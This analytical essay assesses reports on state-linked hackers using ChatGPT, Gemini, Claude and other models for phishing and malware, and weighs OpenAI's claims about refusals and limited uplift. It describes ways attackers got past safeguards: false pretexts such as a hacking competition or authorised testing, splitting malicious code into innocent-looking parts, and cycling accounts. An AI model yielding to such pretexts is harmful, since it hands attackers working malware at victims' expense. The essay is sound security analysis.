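Volexity suspected the attackers of using AI largely because their emails were so strange. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that they sent up to 26 emails within three days, and that some messages mixed English, Mandarin and German. The files that came with the malware included pornographic videos, nonsensical text and Buddhist chants. Volexity thought this incoherence suggested "context-unaware automation", meaning a system that produced and sent material without checking whether it made sense for the recipient.

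Volexity had medium confidence that the group used automation, "LLM or otherwise", to generate and send messages, in some cases with little or no human oversight. It said that no single piece of evidence proved the use of a language model, but that the evidence as a whole strongly supported it. Later accounts were less cautious. CyCraft, for instance, writes that evidence "confirms" the group's use of ChatGPT for phishing and malware. OpenAI's records justify much of that statement, but the oddities in the emails would not be enough on their own.

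The two companies' findings are also not fully independent. OpenAI published its report slightly before Volexity's post in the same week, but the report already linked to the post, giving a different title and a date of October 6. OpenAI evidently knew about Volexity's work before it was published, and Volexity may have known about the ChatGPT accounts when it judged the emails. Still, their evidence differed, because Volexity had the messages that targets received, while OpenAI could see people asking ChatGPT for similar ones.

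Their descriptions of those people are not easy to reconcile. The users OpenAI describes edited their emails for tone and local vocabulary, but someone also sent messages in three languages at once. Another of the users' projects may explain this. OpenAI saw them researching how DeepSeek could help automate mass phishing by reading web pages, compiling a list of targets and writing something likely to interest each one. CyCraft reports that the attackers' targets included outdated staff accounts and placeholder addresses, which a program collecting addresses from websites might well pick up.

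If so, an automated system produced the strangest emails, and people using ChatGPT produced the edited ones. But a simple program without a language model can also collect bad addresses, and OpenAI could not confirm that the users ever built the system or which model it would have used. The incoherent emails are therefore poor evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. The typing mistakes that Proofpoint saw are not evidence against automation either, since a group can automate its emails and still control infected computers by hand.

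Volexity said it did not have enough data to judge whether the group's use of language models had succeeded. It expected the large number of tailored emails to create many opportunities for a break-in, even if some were in the wrong language. That is plausible, because an attacker may need only one recipient to open a file. But a garbled message can put a target on guard, and experts on Taiwan or Uyghur activists may warn each other. The group also used a slower method, which The Hacker News describes as building trust over several emails before sending a malicious link. Volexity's published findings do not show which approach worked better.

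## What OpenAI claimed about refusals and limited uplift

In its reports on the six cases, OpenAI claims that its models refused malicious requests and that the attackers gained little or nothing they could not have found elsewhere. The wording of these claims varies between reports, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

### What each report claimed

In February 2024, OpenAI wrote that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking tasks. It was judging the models in general, while its 2025 claims are about what particular users got from them.

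OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025), the February case on accounts potentially linked to North Korea, combines the claims about refusals and limited uplift by stating that the models either refused each request or offered nothing novel. This would be true whether they refused one request or nearly all of them.

OpenAI's June case on the two Chinese groups, *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), does not mention refusals. OpenAI wrote only that it found no evidence that its models gave the groups "novel capabilities or directions" unavailable from several public sources. OpenAI appears to have made no claim about refusals in the ScopeCreep case either.

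OpenAI made its broadest claims in October. It wrote in its summary that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" and that it had found no evidence of new tactics or novel offensive capabilities. But it mentions refusals only in the case of the Russian-speaking developer, one of three hacking cases. For the Korean- and Chinese-language accounts, it describes what the users asked for and generated, but not whether the models refused anything. They may well have, but the published support for "consistently" comes from one operator.

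OpenAI's wording on capability also varies. In two of the October cases it says it "found no evidence" of novel capabilities, while in "Phish and Scripts" it says its model "did not introduce" any. The first wording is safer because OpenAI can compare its models' answers with public material but cannot see what users later did with those answers.

### Refusals alongside working code

OpenAI says its models refused the Russian-speaking developer's direct requests for exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). But it says the developer also used ChatGPT to "generate and iterate on working code" for credential theft and concealment. OpenAI calls such outputs "not inherently malicious" unless someone misuses them outside its platform.

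Both statements can be true because OpenAI's claim about refusals covers only requests that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application". Nearly every part of a credential stealer has some legitimate application, so a model could help with most of the parts and still meet this standard. The claim is believable, but readers learn little from it about how much help the developer got.

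Dual-use requests are hard to judge one at a time. A password manager needs code that reads passwords saved in a browser so that new customers can import them. A police examiner or a company testing its own security might need similar code. A thief who wants the same code has no reason to say what it is for. A model that refused every such request would probably turn away far more ordinary programmers than thieves.

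Some requests are harder to excuse. OpenAI's table for the two Panda groups lists generating techniques for disguising code and resisting analysis "for malware development". The table does not show whether the user stated that purpose or OpenAI's investigators inferred it. The request was openly malicious if the user stated it, but otherwise it may have looked like a request from a programmer who wanted to stop competitors from copying a product.

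An attacker may also get help after a refusal. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked user who asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system the user had already broken into. Gemini refused to give a detailed answer on safety grounds. The user then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The user reused the excuse for other work. A count of refusals would correctly include the first exchange, even though the attacker went on to get help. The developer in OpenAI's October report got help by asking for components one at a time, with no reported cover story.

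Even if a model keeps refusing, an operation may go ahead. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. This case involved propaganda rather than hacking, but a malware developer can also turn to other tools.

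OpenAI addresses the dual-use problem by judging patterns of behaviour rather than single requests. This is sensible, but a pattern takes time to appear, so the model may have answered many requests before OpenAI bans anyone. It also works less well when people spread their work across accounts, as the ScopeCreep developer did. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing automated systems that attackers used to register and cycle through accounts.

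OpenAI published no refusal rates, prompt counts or transcripts for the 2025 hacking cases. It has a good reason to withhold transcripts, which could show attackers what wording works, but that reason does not apply to a count of requests and refusals. In October it did publish an estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to carry them out.

OpenAI has been more specific about individual answers in other cases. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes how its models answered a request to design a system for monitoring online opinion. They produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. A few descriptions like this in the malware cases would have made the refusal claim much easier to judge.

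### Faster work without new techniques

The claim about novel capability is more convincing, because most of the techniques in the six cases are old and well documented. But it leaves out much of what an attacker might want from a model. In "Phish and Scripts", OpenAI says the users mainly sought "incremental efficiency", such as ready-to-send phishing emails and shorter rounds of routine coding. It lists the likely advantages as fewer language errors, faster code for connecting existing tools, and quicker adjustments after a failure. These are forms of uplift, although none requires a new technique.

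An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a developer needs 40 working days to write each new version of a credential stealer, and each version infects 500 computers before antivirus programs can detect it. In a working year of 240 days, the developer releases six versions and infects 3,000 computers. Now suppose a model halves the development time to 20 days, using only techniques that anyone can look up. The developer then releases 12 versions and infects 6,000 computers, 3,000 more than without the model, despite gaining no novel capability.

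The gain would be smaller if something else slowed the attacker. If spreading each version took another 40 days of work that the model could not speed up, using the model would shorten the whole cycle from 80 days to 60. The developer would release four versions a year instead of three, and infections would rise by a third, from 1,500 to 2,000. OpenAI gives no figures for time saved, so nobody can do this calculation for the real cases.

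Novel capability is still worth tracking because a new kind of attack can catch every defender unprepared, and because investigators can check a model's answer against public sources. Uplift is harder to measure because it depends on what the attacker would have done without the model, which nobody observes.

However, a person may be unable to use information even when it is public. The "Phish and Scripts" users could have hired someone to write polite Japanese emails, but a model did this cheaply and let them revise each message as often as they liked. A model found to provide no novel capability may therefore still have helped its users a little or a lot.

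### Evidence from other companies

Other companies have described attackers who relied on AI more heavily. The table below lists five examples, but only the last clearly involves an OpenAI product. That example comes from *GREYVIBE* (Hassan Nejad, 2026), a report for the Finnish security company WithSecure about a Russian-speaking group.

| Example | Who reported it | Model involved |
|---|---|---|
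| PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Qwen, a Chinese open model |
| PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware meant to rewrite itself | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Gemini |
| A largely automated espionage campaign | Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude |
| An exploit for a previously unknown flaw | Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Unknown, but probably not Gemini |
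| GREYVIBE's attacks, mainly on Ukraine | Hassan Nejad, May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini and an image generator |

PROMPTSTEAL differs from anything in OpenAI's six cases because the malware itself queries a model while it runs. It posed as an image generator while it queried Qwen in the background for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents, then ran whatever came back. Google Threat Intelligence Group had not previously seen malware do this in a live operation. A competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, so only the method was new. It is unclear how OpenAI's test would classify this case.

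PROMPTFLUX was less advanced. One version was supposed to have Gemini rewrite its code every hour to avoid antivirus programs, but at that stage the malware could not compromise a computer. Much as OpenAI did, Google described some other misuse of Gemini as improving productivity rather than providing novel capabilities.

Anthropic's case shows how much an attacker may gain from automation alone. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, for 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, and broke into a few of them. The attackers gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be doing authorised security testing. They relied mostly on existing open-source tools. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work.

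One of the Panda users in OpenAI's June 2025 case had researched similar automation. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese actor running two automated testing tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. OpenAI's finding of no new tactics may have been fair in October 2025, but it was soon out of date for the field as a whole.

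The clearest example of a novel capability is the zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026, which used a flaw the software's maker did not yet know about. It bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool, but an attacker would still need a valid username and password. Google had high confidence that criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The criminals had planned a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by finding the exploit first.

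Nobody could have looked up this flaw in public sources, so the case would meet OpenAI's test if a model found the flaw. But Google does not identify the model, and it published the case seven months after OpenAI's October report, so the case does not show that OpenAI was wrong about its own users in 2025.

### GREYVIBE and ChatGPT

GREYVIBE is the closest comparison, because it involved ChatGPT and was active before OpenAI published its October report. Hassan Nejad dates the group's attacks to at least August 2025 and many of its test files to June. Its targets included Ukrainian soldiers, government bodies and businesses. The group appears to have used AI for fake websites and their pictures, loaders, obfuscation, a RAT called LegionRelay, and scripts it ran on infected computers.

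The evidence that GREYVIBE used AI is strong, but the evidence about ChatGPT is narrower. The examples that point to named products are markers in images. The code contains many explanatory comments of the kind language models write, including one that seems to record the group's request for a particular technique, but these comments do not show which model wrote them. ChatGPT may have helped with the malware, or only with the lures.

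In its press release, WithSecure (2026) says AI now lets groups develop custom malware and run long campaigns that they couldn't have managed before. This claim and OpenAI's conclusion could both be right, although they sound like opposites, because a weak group could build its tools entirely from public techniques and still become much more dangerous.

However, WithSecure cannot show what GREYVIBE would have managed without AI. Hassan Nejad rates the group's skill as low to moderate, partly because of its repeated security mistakes. But he also found possible links to the criminals behind TrickBot, a major malware operation, and people with that background might have written or bought custom malware anyway. In its press release, WithSecure attributes all of the group's main malware to AI assistance. That is hard to reconcile with the full report, in which Hassan Nejad cannot establish who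 created the original version of PhantomRelay, another of the group's RATs.

The group's use of AI may also have helped investigators. WithSecure thinks a model helped write LegionRelay, which had design flaws that let the company watch the group's activity for months. Human programmers make such mistakes too, but a developer who relies on a model to make up for missing skills may be less likely to notice them.

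### Stronger models in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 claims concern models much weaker at hacking than its current ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes two risk levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. In February 2026, after all six cases, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

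Within seven months, Astra became the first Critical model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI ran that test with access that ordinary users do not have.

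A model like this can provide novel capabilities, because public sources don't describe unknown flaws. OpenAI can no longer argue that its strongest model gives skilled attackers little help. Its case for releasing Astra depends on safeguards that keep attackers from using these capabilities.

OpenAI now publishes some refusal figures. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These results show that a model can refuse many requests and still answer a substantial share of deliberately disguised ones. The tests were designed to be difficult and left out OpenAI's other defences, such as separate programs that check for misuse. They do not measure how often the 2025 models refused real attackers.

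The safeguards also address some of the weaknesses in the 2025 cases. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on September 3, that it had trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. It also said it had improved its safeguards' ability to take several conversations into account. This could help against someone like the October developer, who kept returning to the same code, but it may do less against a throwaway account with no history. OpenAI expects the extra checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

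It is hard to tell how well these measures work against real malware developers. OpenAI's February 2026 report covers scams and influence operations, and its June report covers two Chinese influence campaigns. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company banned Russian accounts for spreading such content and promoting a dubious think tank. None of these is a malware case. Hackers may still be using ChatGPT, since OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and GREYVIBE was still active in April 2026.
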